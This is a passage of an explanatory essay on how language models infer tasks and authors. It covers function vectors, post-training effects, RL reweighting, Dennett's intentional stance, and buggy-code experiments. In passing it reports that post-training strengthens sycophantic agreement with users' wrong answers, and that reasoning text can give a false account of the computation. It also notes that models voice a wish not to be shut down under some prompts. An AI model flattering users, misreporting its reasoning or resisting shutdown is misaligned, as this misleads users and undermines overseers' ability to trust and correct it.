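In both the base and the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B, the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 heads in common. In both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they had 4 in common. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, since the models have 672 and 1,024 heads respectively. The mechanisms therefore overlap far more than they would by chance, but most of the selected heads differ.

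Task information from instructions is also spread across more heads. In the four main models, the average effect of the top 20 heads for demonstrations was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top 20 for instructions. A cut-off at 20 heads may therefore miss more of what an instruction does and make the overlap look smaller than it is.

Davidson and colleagues also found that, in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, instruction heads had a larger average effect on prompts with demonstrations (0.0037) than demonstration heads had on prompts with instructions (0.0019). They conclude that instructions use heads with a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and that the ability to learn from demonstrations is more basic. But all the leading effects are larger with demonstrations. As a share of the effect of each prompt type's own top heads, the figures are 25% and 28%, which reverses the order. Better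 evidence comes from vectors that combine the heads for one kind of prompt with activations from the other. In most tests, instruction heads with activations from demonstrations gave higher accuracy than demonstration heads with activations from instructions.

Another test added the instruction and demonstration vectors at the same time. This worked better than either vector alone in three of the four main models. A control added a single vector twice. In some models and tests, this did about as well as adding both vectors, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. The control matched the combination less often at the best layers and when the vector and the test prompt were of different types. This suggests that some of the gain may come from the two vectors carrying different information, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

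The study covers only simple tasks with short answers and models with at most 8 billion weights, with one run per condition and one method of extracting a representation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method didn't find.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also both have "lexical task heads", attention heads that represent a task in words. The base versions usually have fewer of these heads, but the locations largely overlap with those in the post-trained versions and the effects are comparable.

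### What post-training changes inside the model

Davidson and colleagues inserted vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models for five pairs of models. If post-training builds new machinery for instructions, these vectors should do nothing in the base models. In three base models, however, accuracy rose almost to the level that the vectors produced in the post-trained versions. The weights of these base models had not changed, so they must already have been able to use such a vector and only lacked a reliable way to form it from the instruction. The transfer had little or a slightly negative effect in the two Llama 3.2 models, which their developers had distilled from larger ones.

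Across the four released versions of OLMo 2, function vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised training on instructions and again after training on preferences. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made almost no difference. Accuracy with the prompts themselves rose only slightly, from 85.7% in the base version to 87.0% after supervised training, and was also 87.0% in the final version.

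Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked at an earlier point in the prompt, the last token of the instruction, where a model has processed the instruction but not the query. They recorded the residual stream there and inserted it into a run that contained only a filler token and the query. To keep the rest of the prompt constant, they used pairs of tasks that share a query, such as giving the antonym or the comparative of an adjective.

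The inserted vectors made the right answer more likely, so the models had summarised the instruction before they reached the query. Demonstrations seem to work differently, since Li and colleagues found that a usable representation usually appears only just before an answer. Inserting the instruction vectors at two layers together, such as the third and seventh when the question was whether an animal can fly, helped more than the sum of the two separate effects, so testing one layer at a time would underestimate them.

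Base versions of OLMo 2 also formed such vectors, though in different layers, and the post-trained versions spread them over more layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the base model can summarise the instruction, but that instruction tuning is indispensable for the summary to select the later computations that solve the task. "Indispensable" seems too strong for instruction following in general, given the base model's high accuracy in Davidson and colleagues' tests, but it may be accurate for the particular pathways that the post-trained versions use.

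In Llama models, these later computations begin at a fairly definite depth. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) replaced the activations of an instruction's keywords with those of different keywords. This often changed the answer when done up to a certain layer, but rarely after it.

Other comparisons also find that tuning changes the strength of components the model already had. Pandere and Ranka (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, using three pairs of base and tuned models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Largely the same late attention heads determined whether the model followed the prompt or what it had learned, both before and after instruction tuning, with an overlap between 0.60 and 0.82 on a scale up to 1. But the tuning changed how much each head contributed. The tuned models rejected a brief false statement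 far more often than the base models did, so tuning did not make them more obedient to the prompt.

For opinions, post-training had the opposite effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions where the prompt asserts a wrong answer. The attention heads that carry the asserted answer exist in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after post-training (0.116 against 0.051). The heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. The researchers could not use the sentence "I believe the answer is" for the base model, because only post-training establishes that "I" in a prompt means the user and "you" means the model.

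The changes can also be specific to certain inputs. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations throughout their layers on web text, but their activations in the later layers differed on instructions.

Most of these studies examine supervised and preference training of small models. There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, and it is less consistent. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning made activations stronger and spread them over more connections, while a common form of preference training had weaker and inconsistent effects. The final stage of OLMo 2's training, which used reinforcement learning, had only a small effect on function vectors, but this is a single example and may not be typical.

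### What the probabilities mean after post-training

After post-training, the model still generates text one token at a time, but its next-token distribution estimates something different. After supervised instruction tuning, which uses the same type of loss as pretraining, the distribution estimates how the writers of the training answers would continue the text. The argument that a good predictor must infer the task from the prompt therefore still applies at this stage.

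Reinforcement learning has no correct next token. The model generates a whole output y for a prompt x, and a program or another model gives it a reward r(x, y). A common version of the training maximises

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the model in training, p is a fixed reference model, usually the one from the previous stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible solution is

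q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The ideal result is the reference distribution with each output reweighted according to its reward. For example, the reference model might answer a math question immediately 70% of the time and write out its working the other 30%. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.5, the weight of a correct output is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

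| How the output begins | Reference probability | Correct answers after this beginning | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | 0.70 | 20% | 0.47 |
| With working | 0.30 | 80% | 0.53 |

In this invented case, overall accuracy rises from 38% to 82%. The reward depends only on the answer, but training also makes the first token of the working more probable, because a correct answer tends to follow it. The 0.53 depends on the reward and on β, neither of which has a counterpart in the pretraining text, so it doesn't estimate how often people write out their working.

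The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. If the reward accurately measures correctness, one can read the result as a prediction of the text that would follow if the answer were known to be right. If the reward measures what users like, the prediction assumes only that a user would like the answer. Without the penalty, the link to the reference model disappears, because any distribution over the outputs with the highest reward is equally good.

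Real training also stops short of the ideal solution and finds its outputs by sampling, so it can hardly reinforce an output that the starting model never produces. Pretraining therefore still shapes what the model does, even when the model's probabilities no longer estimate human text. Askell and colleagues warned in 2021 that a prompt may only get a model to imitate some mixture of its training text. For example, a model that imitates a helpful person may imply that it can book a flight, because a person could.

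### Reasoning as added context

Many current models generate a passage of reasoning before they answer. This passage enters the context like any other text, so the probability of an answer *a* to a prompt *x* becomes a sum over possible passages *r*:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

In a single run, the program samples one passage and the model computes the answer from it. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24. If the model has written that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, attention heads can copy both numbers from the context, and the model only has to add them. Without the passage, it would have to do the whole multiplication in a fixed number of layers before the first token of the answer. If the sampler had picked 350 instead of 340, the later tokens would depend on the wrong number.

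A model can also restate the instruction before answering. If a user asks for a short poem with a title and no commas, the model may first list these requirements, which puts them much closer to the answer than the user's message is. But a requirement can be in the context without affecting the output. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a model that mentioned the title, the 13-sentence limit and the ban on commas in its reasoning, then wrote a poem that didn't meet the requirements. After reinforcement learning on following instructions, its poems matched its reasoning, and it also improved on two broader tests of instruction following.

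This training strengthened the second factor in the sum, the influence of the written passage on the answer. Rewarding correct answers can also change the first factor by making useful passages more common. Neither effect requires the passage to describe how the model reaches its answer. Training rewards a passage for making a good answer more probable, and a false account of the computation could do that as well as a true one.

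## The intentional stance: explaining a continuation by what someone wants

Most people who see "fromage" after the cheese prompt would say that the model knows French and is trying to translate, without mentioning weights or attention heads. The philosopher Daniel Dennett studied this kind of explanation for decades. He called the practice of predicting what a system will do from what it believes and wants the intentional stance. He starts with the practical question of whether such explanations yield good predictions and leaves the question of real minds for later.

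### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three stances that someone playing chess against a computer could adopt to predict its moves.

An opponent using the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy that goes in until a move comes out. This would work in principle but take enormous labour. In practice, people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a flooded machine won't work.

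From the design stance, the opponent predicts the machine's next move from what its parts are for. Someone who has the program can work out the move by following its instructions, without knowing what the circuits are made of, provided that every part works as designed. The description can be more or less detailed, since its smallest parts may be transistors, multipliers or whole routines for generating strategies.

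From the intentional stance, a person playing against a chess computer predicts its move by working out the best one, given the rules and aims of chess and the information the machine has. Dennett thought this was a human player's best hope, because the best chess computers of the time had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The method assumes that the machine is both well designed and working properly, so it fails wherever the program has a weakness.

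Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned the intentional stance into a recipe:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs.

In the second step, Dennett assumes by default that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Attributing a false belief to it requires a special explanation, such as an unreliable informant.

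### Predictions as the test

Anyone can apply this recipe to anything. Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and he correctly predicts that it won't move. The prediction is useless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, the stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

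A prediction can be useful without singling out one event. Dennett writes in a footnote to *Real Patterns* (1991) that the intentional stance can usually eliminate 90% of the legal moves in chess. A language model's loss measures the same kind of gain. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. If thinking about what a translator would write narrows the choice to four equally likely tokens, and one of them comes next, the loss is 1.4.

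*Real Patterns* connects prediction with compression. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars, a short description of the bars plus a list of exceptions takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. Noise reduces the saving. If one dot in four, chosen at random, has the wrong colour, even the best code based on the bars needs about 730 bits, and if half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

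A simple pattern with many exceptions can be more useful than an accurate one that is hard to compute. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for frequent errors, while Brown has found further regularities in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction, and both can get rich. The stances involve the same trade-off. Predictions from the design stance are more reliable than those from the intentional stance, and those from the physical stance are more reliable still, but the extra reliability usually requires an impractical amount of computation.

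### The translation prompt from each stance

The table applies the stances to "Translate English to French: cheese =>", using the invented probability from the beginning. The design stance appears three times because we can describe a language model's design in terms of its arithmetic, its components or its training.

| Stance | Basis of the prediction | Prediction | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
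| Physical | Voltages in the chips | The exact output | Nothing in principle, but nobody could do the calculation |
| Design: arithmetic | The weights and the formulas of the network | A probability of 0.847 for "fromage" | A fault in the hardware or software |
| Design: components | Function-vector heads bring the task to the last position | A French word for the query | Other components matter more for this prompt |
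| Design: training | Pretraining fits predictions to the training text | Whatever usually follows such a line | The prompt is unlike the training text |
| Intentional | Someone who knows French wants to translate "cheese" | "fromage" or "le fromage" | Nobody involved wants to translate |

The intentional prediction takes a second, needs no access to the model, and also works for "bread" and for a prompt with a colon instead of an arrow. A more exact method could miss a real pattern, as Dennett illustrates with Martians who use perfect physics to predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares by telephone. They miss the pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, countless different prompts lead to "fromage".

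One can describe that pattern as "text that translates into French" without mentioning anyone's wants. Mentioning beliefs and desires helps only when they combine. A pupil who wants full marks but thinks that "librairie" is French for "library" will write "librairie", which means a bookshop. A teacher who knows the correct word will write "bibliothèque" in an answer key and "librairie" in a list of common mistakes. An observer can cover the 100 combinations of ten aims and ten states of belief with 20 descriptions, whereas a list of tasks would need 100 entries.

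The stance also has clear limits here. It does not predict that the probability is 0.847 rather than 0.7, or that capital letters or an extra space will change the accuracy of some models. A rational translator would ignore such details, so from the intentional stance their effects are noise.

### Whose intention?

The "someone" in the last row of the table could be the network, the implied author of the text, or the assistant character that speaks for the model in a dialogue. The choice affects the prediction. Suppose the cheese line appears under the heading "Exercise 4".

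| Who has the intention | What they want | What they believe | Predicted continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | To predict the next token accurately | On worksheets, exercises usually follow exercises | Probably "bread =>", possibly "fromage" |
| The implied author, a teacher | To set exercises | The pupils need practice with words for food | "bread =>" |
| The assistant | To help the user | The user doesn't know the French word | "fromage" |

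Someone who says a base model "failed to follow the instruction" when it wrote "bread =>" is probably applying the third row to a system that fits the first two.

Saying that the network "wants to predict accurately" is shorthand for what training selected for, since nothing scores its predictions in ordinary use. In the table, the network's want and the teacher's want lead to much the same prediction, because the best way to predict a purposeful writer is to follow the writer's purpose. The two predictions differ where the text doesn't follow such a purpose. For example, after the last sentence of a news article, the most probable next words on a web page may be a request to accept cookies, which the journalist didn't plan.

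In a detective novel, the butler falsely tells the inspector that he spent the evening in the garden. The butler wants to deceive the inspector, the novelist wants to plant a clue, and a network with low loss gives the sentence a high probability. The false sentence is therefore no evidence that the network has a false belief or is lying.

### Predicting writers

Reynolds and McDonell argue that the implied author matters because people wrote most of GPT-3's training text. A model that predicts this text approximates whatever determined the words in it, including the writers' psychology and the world they were writing about. Predicting how a person would continue a passage requires considering what that person intends and what the words refer to. They conclude that finding a prompt that will produce a particular continuation requires considering the same things.

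Reynolds and McDonell distinguish this approach from treating GPT-3 as a person. The model's distribution covers every way a person could continue the prompt, so an ambiguous prompt can lead to continuations that no single writer would produce. This is the mixture formula with authors in place of tasks. They advise writing prompts that are consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones. For instance, if a user tells GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes, the result could be a comic dialogue with a speaker who finds the user wrong about everything and grows more and more exasperated. They expect a conversation between a teacher and a student to work more reliably, because it implies all the desired qualities.

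Reynolds and McDonell's argument shows that information about writers' intentions would help a predictor, but not how much of this information a network has learned, or in what form. Shallow clues can often replace it. For example, three exclamation marks can be enough to suggest that a review is sarcastic. Reynolds and McDonell also note that GPT-3 had limited ability to predict text whose writer would have done a lot of silent reasoning between words.

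In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus developed a similar idea into the simulator view, which compares the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to the objects that obey those laws. On this view, goals belong to the characters, and the same network can write both sides of an argument.

Dennett's *Real Patterns*, written long before language models, illustrates the comparison with the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off. At every step, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. In principle, one could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. It would be useful to treat this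 arrangement as wanting checkmate, but there would be no point in treating the rule that way.

The comparison is imperfect because a network is much harder to separate from its characters than a law of physics is from the objects that obey it. The rule of the Game of Life contains nothing about chess, while a network's weights contain French vocabulary, chess openings and the habits of many kinds of writer. Post-training also makes one character, the assistant, appear in almost every conversation.

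In 2023, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds applied a related idea to chatbots, proposing that a chatbot plays a role and that phrases like "I want" belong to the role. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. If it has answered 15 questions and the probabilities for its final answer are now 0.5 for an apple, 0.3 for a tomato and 0.2 for a cherry, generating that answer several times from the same point will produce different objects. "It is playing someone who has thought of an object" therefore predicts the chatbot's answers better than "it is thinking of an apple". The case is different if the model first writes "apple" in its reasoning, because all its later answers can depend on that word.

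### A rule without wants

We can also predict a continuation without ascribing wants to anyone. We work out what the best next-token prediction about the training text would be, given the facts the network has learned and its ability to reason. This rule belongs to the design stance because it assumes that the network is the kind of system that training selects for.

The rule still contains an intentional idea, since it depends on what the network knows. Dennett argues that having information is as much an intentional notion as believing. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English has its information in one sense, but not in a sense that helps predict his actions. Similarly, a fact may be stored in a network's weights without influencing its output in a particular context.

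Applying the rule also involves considering the author, because the best prediction of a worksheet depends on what the teacher is doing. The rule therefore usually matches the implied-author reading, and it also covers cookie requests and scanning errors. It conflicts most clearly with the view that every model is trying to give its user a good answer.

### A prompt full of careless errors

A good answer to the prompt "pls transalte to frensh: i recieved you're letter yesterday =>" is "J'ai reçu votre lettre hier." A careless one is "jai recu votre letre hier", which lacks an apostrophe, a cedilla and a "t".

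Dennett discusses this kind of carelessness in *Real Patterns* and includes a deliberately misspelt sentence about its own likely "effoct" on the copy editor. He wanted the misspellings to appear in print, but didn't mind which ones. He distinguishes three attitudes to noise: preserving every detail, preserving only the amount of noise, and ignoring or removing it. A photocopy preserves every detail. A faithful continuation of careless text makes new errors at about the same rate. A helper ignores the user's errors and writes correct French.

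For a base model, the design-stance rule requires an estimate of who wrote the page. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of page | Probability given the prompt | Probability of correct French |
|---|---|---|
| One careless person wrote both the question and the answer | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| A careful person answered a careless question | 0.3 | 0.95 |

The probability of correct French is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.50. If the prompt also includes the line "Answer from a professional translator:", and that line is 20 times as likely on the second kind of page as on the first, the probability of the second kind rises to 0.90 and the probability of correct French to 0.88. Someone who assumed the model was simply trying to help would have predicted about 0.95 in both cases.

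The network and what it has learned about French stay the same whoever the prompt suggests is writing, so a careless translation is weak evidence that a base model cannot do better. A tester can check by changing the parts of the prompt that suggest who is writing while keeping the sentence to be translated the same.

After instruction training, the design-stance rule also predicts good French, like the helper reading, because the people or models that write the sample answers presumably spell correctly even when the request is misspelled. A correct translation from an assistant therefore can't show whether "it wants to help" is more than shorthand for "it continues the text as a helpful person would". To find out, researchers need cases where the two readings still lead to different predictions, such as code that already contains bugs.

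The stance can easily become as empty here as it was for the lectern, because an observer can describe the implied author to fit the answer, for example by calling the author careless after a careless answer. To avoid this, the observer has to specify the author's aims and beliefs before seeing the answer. Dennett accepts that one can rescue almost any attribution by adding further beliefs. His example is a woman who supposedly didn't believe a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. He regards the need for such additions as a sign that the interpretation is wrong.

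### Objections that would change a prediction

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (Angelou, 2024) defends applying the stance to language models. Angelou argues that knowing about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone prompt a model. She also argues that a model is less like a tool and more like a developing organism, because developers train it to find the solution to a task instead of programming the solution themselves. She points out that researchers already describe models in terms of reasoning and goals, and that experiments borrowed from human psychology have produced measurable results.

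Her account attributes beliefs, desires and goals to language models, but not all to the same entity. The beliefs come from the training text, so they seem to belong to the network. Her example of a desire is a wish not to be shut down. Models express this wish under certain prompts, so it fits a character the model plays better than the network. The goal is either the task a user has assigned or, in a broader sense, modelling text. A prediction that combines the network's beliefs with a character's desires may be wrong about both. For example, a character in a story set in 1850 should not know about aeroplanes, although the network has information about them.

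Readers raised two further problems in comments on the essay. One argued that there are several intentional stances, because people fill in different details for thermostats and for humans. For example, nobody expects a thermostat that "wants" a warm room to make long-term plans. Someone who assumes the human details for a language model will make bad predictions, and the right details have to come from experience with such models. Another reader pointed to "shocking gaps", such as invented facts, where the stance fails. If such gaps are common, Angelou's claim that the best models' outputs are in practice indistinguishable from those of humans is too strong.

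These objections, and the sensitivity of some models to formatting, show where the intentional stance will predict badly. They don't rule the stance out, since Dennett never claimed that it works perfectly, even for people, who forget things, get tired and deceive themselves. But they make it less valuable wherever the design-stance rule predicts better with similar effort. A person can often apply that rule in seconds, as in the careless-prompt case, so Angelou's view that mental vocabulary is indispensable doesn't follow from the difficulty of tracing the weights.

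### Objections about real minds

Other objections, such as one to the word "believes", would not change any prediction. A network uses the same calculation to complete a sentence about the capital of France and one about the address of Sherlock Holmes, and on its own it cannot check either against the world. On this view, "the model believes that Paris is the capital" is harmless as shorthand but misleading if taken literally. The word fits better for a larger system that can use a camera or look things up.

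A text-only model's lack of contact with the world does affect some predictions, since the model can't observe today's weather. But the intentional stance already allows for this, because Dennett's default rule is to attribute to a system only the truths that its experience has made available.

Dennett's position on real belief became bolder over time. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not say that a chess computer really had beliefs, and that one could call them "belief-analogues" and reach the same predictions. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in great variety is a believer in the fullest sense, though he added that this condition is demanding. If someone connected a thermostat to a water tank, the state we call its belief about the room could just as well be about the water level. The more ways a system has of sensing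 and acting, the fewer such substitutions are possible, and the more definite the content of its beliefs becomes. Language models are an awkward case for this criterion because they have an extremely rich internal structure but, if they process only text, a very narrow connection to the world.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers could then read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training data, so it had not just memorised games.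 Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the objection that such models only predict words by pointing out that representing the world can be a means of doing so.

They reach no firm conclusion on the second part. A system has beliefs and desires only if its outputs are stable enough that the pursuit of goals best explains them, and they consider the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. They mostly ask whether the network represents information and whether the chatbot built on it acts. This fits the separation of bearers, since the system that holds the information may not be the character that seems to act on it.

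Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether one can explain a model's meaningful output without attributing beliefs or intentions to the model. In the library view, a model passes on meaning that human writers put into its training text, as a photocopier passes on the meaning of a page. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. If a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the result is false but still meaningful, because its words and structure both come from people. A language model's new sentences can likewise get their meaning from its training text.

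The harder problem for the library view is a new name for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training text. They consider four other human sources for this reference and find a difficulty with each:

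- Human feedback during training cannot be essential, because models without it also produce meaningful text.
- The developers may have built the model for another purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are.
- The prompt could have come from a random process, with no user who intended anything.
- If a reader's interpretation were enough, words that the wind had formed in sand would be meaningful too, unless the theory could exclude them.

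A librarian could decide to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a language model could do the same under interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation has to be accurate, cover many different circumstances and yield predictions easily. An apple's "desire to fall" is a poor explanation because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that explaining a model's behaviour as next-word prediction may be accurate but is hard to use, while explaining it by beliefs and desires is much easier and still mostly accurate. For interpretationists, this is evidence that language models really have beliefs and desires, although not that they are conscious.

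This argument depends on the alternative being hard to use. Fully calculating the next token is certainly hard, but applying the design-stance rule isn't. If that rule counts as an explanation in terms of next-word prediction, Lederman and Mahowald's comparison is less one-sided. Their example also leaves open whether Robespierre was named by the network or by the assistant it was portraying.

Another sceptical argument starts from the premise that language models have no communicative intentions and concludes that their outputs are meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this premise is itself a claim about the model's psychology, so it can't settle whether the model has one. They also use an example to separate the question of whether words have meaning from the question of whether their speaker has a psychology. A person who knows no French might read French sentences aloud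 from a phonetic script. It may be unclear whether the sentences have meaning when that person says them, but the person certainly has beliefs and desires. Conversely, a language model's "fromage" could mean cheese to everyone who reads it even if the model intended nothing. The probability of "fromage" after the cheese prompt is the same whether or not the model intended anything.

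## Tests of whether models infer an author's aims and beliefs

Imagining a writer can help a person predict what a language model will generate, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a writer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the stronger claim that the network itself can represent a writer's likely aims and beliefs. Researchers can test this claim by looking inside the network and by changing the prompt.

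Andreas claims that current models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text as they predict the next word. These representations then influence the continuation, as a writer's intentions influence what they write. But models often fail at this. For example, one version of GPT-3 produced a text in which the narrator's mother had always made them grilled cheese, yet they had never eaten it before she died.

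His reason for expecting such representations starts from how people write. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, which lead to an intention I to communicate something, which in turn leads to a text U. The probability of a text is then

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D)

where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. This is the mixture formula with states of mind in place of tasks. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone in the training text believes this, so a good prediction requires some estimate of what else such a person would believe.

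### An encyclopedia with three types of author

Andreas used an artificial encyclopedia to test whether a language model infers an author's beliefs. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, including any contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

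Of the articles that the trained network generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O. A linear classifier applied to the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy, which is probably close to the maximum. If the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, a type O author has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing five in a row from the same set. Since a third of the authors are type O, even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time after five statements.

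To test whether this information affects the output, Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state for type A articles. The network then produced type A statements 89% of the time.

However, an author's beliefs in this experiment are just a list of statements. If set A contained facts about birds and set B facts about fish, the results could be the same, and we would say that the network had identified the topic. The experiment shows that a network can recover a hidden variable behind a document and use it, but identifying a topic would explain the results as well as inferring an author's beliefs would.

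### The sentiment neuron

Andreas's main example from real text is an experiment by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The network predicted one byte (roughly one letter) at a time.

One of the 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A suitable threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews from another website with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively, although one of the negative samples began "Great little item".

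Andreas interprets the unit as a representation of the reviewer's intention to express an attitude, but it could equally represent the text's tone. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of the review's local sentiment, which can change from one sentence to the next, while a reviewer's overall verdict usually doesn't. They also cite an older classifier, based on phrases of up to three words, that classified 91.9% of the same film reviews correctly, so most of the information is available from the wording alone. Sarcastic reviews would be a better test, because their wording doesn't match the writer's attitude.

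The evidence on beliefs has a similar weakness. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas studied two small language models on descriptions of laboratory procedures and text adventures. Linear classifiers predicted the state of objects, such as whether a beaker was empty, from the models' activations with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a beaker as empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that the models tracked the described situation, but it doesn't show that they tracked anyone's belief about it. The descriptions were accurate, so the narrator's belief always matched the beaker's actual state. A test of belief would need a narrator who is wrong about the beaker.

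### Buggy code as a prompt

Code is better than ordinary prose for testing how a model responds to a careless author, because a researcher can run a program to check whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, a group of GPT models trained further on public code, and includes an early version of this test. The Codex researchers thought it more fitting to describe Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt in the manner of its training text than to help the user. They predicted that Codex would follow confused code with more confused code even if it could do better.

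Errors in a prompt are evidence about who wrote it, as with the misspelt translation request. In an invented example, 20% of programmers are careless and write bugs into 40% of their functions, while the rest write bugs into 5% of theirs.

| Code in the prompt | Probability that the author is careless | Probability of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Three correct functions | 0.06 | 0.07 |
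| Three functions with bugs | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The Codex researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 programming problems. The bugs were ordinary mistakes, such as counting one item too many, and the code usually ran without an error message. They then tested Codex on 158 problems, each preceded by three examples with correct solutions, three with subtle bugs, or no examples. The examples never included the problem that Codex had to solve.

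Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap increased with model size. Instructing it in a comment to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, as in the table.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code in absolute terms, even after buggy examples. It attributes the growing gap to imitation, since buggy code is probably more likely to be followed by more buggy code. Model size would matter on this account because a small model fails most problems anyway, so imitating bugs can't lower its performance much.

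The result is consistent with Codex inferring a careless author, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other explanations. Buggy examples might confuse a model because they are unusual input, though the Codex researchers thought this unlikely to be a large factor, since public code contains many such bugs. Codex could also have copied a type of mistake from the examples, or learned that some pages contain poor code without representing anything about the people who write them.

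Later studies with similar titles mostly test something else. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), the potential bug was in the unfinished function itself, so a correct completion had to work around it. On one set of problems, four models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% at the first attempt without the potential bug, and between 0.5% and 3.1% with it. Sometimes the models' most common completions did not change, which suggests that the models had missed the bug and so could not have used it as evidence about the code's author.

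Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models real Java code that stopped just before a line that had once contained a bug. GPT-4 completed the line correctly in 12% of cases, compared with 30% for ordinary code. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. The code in the prompt need not have contained any sign of carelessness. Models that had memorised the faulty line, or were prone to the same mistake, would produce this result.

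### Insecure code and the newest coding agents

Coding agents are language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same programming task several times and changed only the security of other code in the project. Their design separates two explanations that the Codex experiment could not, although they were not testing a theory about authors.

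| Other code in the project | Prediction if the agent infers a careless or careful author | Prediction if the agent copies relevant patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Has a flaw that the new code could also have | Less secure code | Less secure code |
| Has only flaws that don't apply to the new code | Less secure code | No change |
| Handles the relevant risk correctly | More secure code | More secure code |

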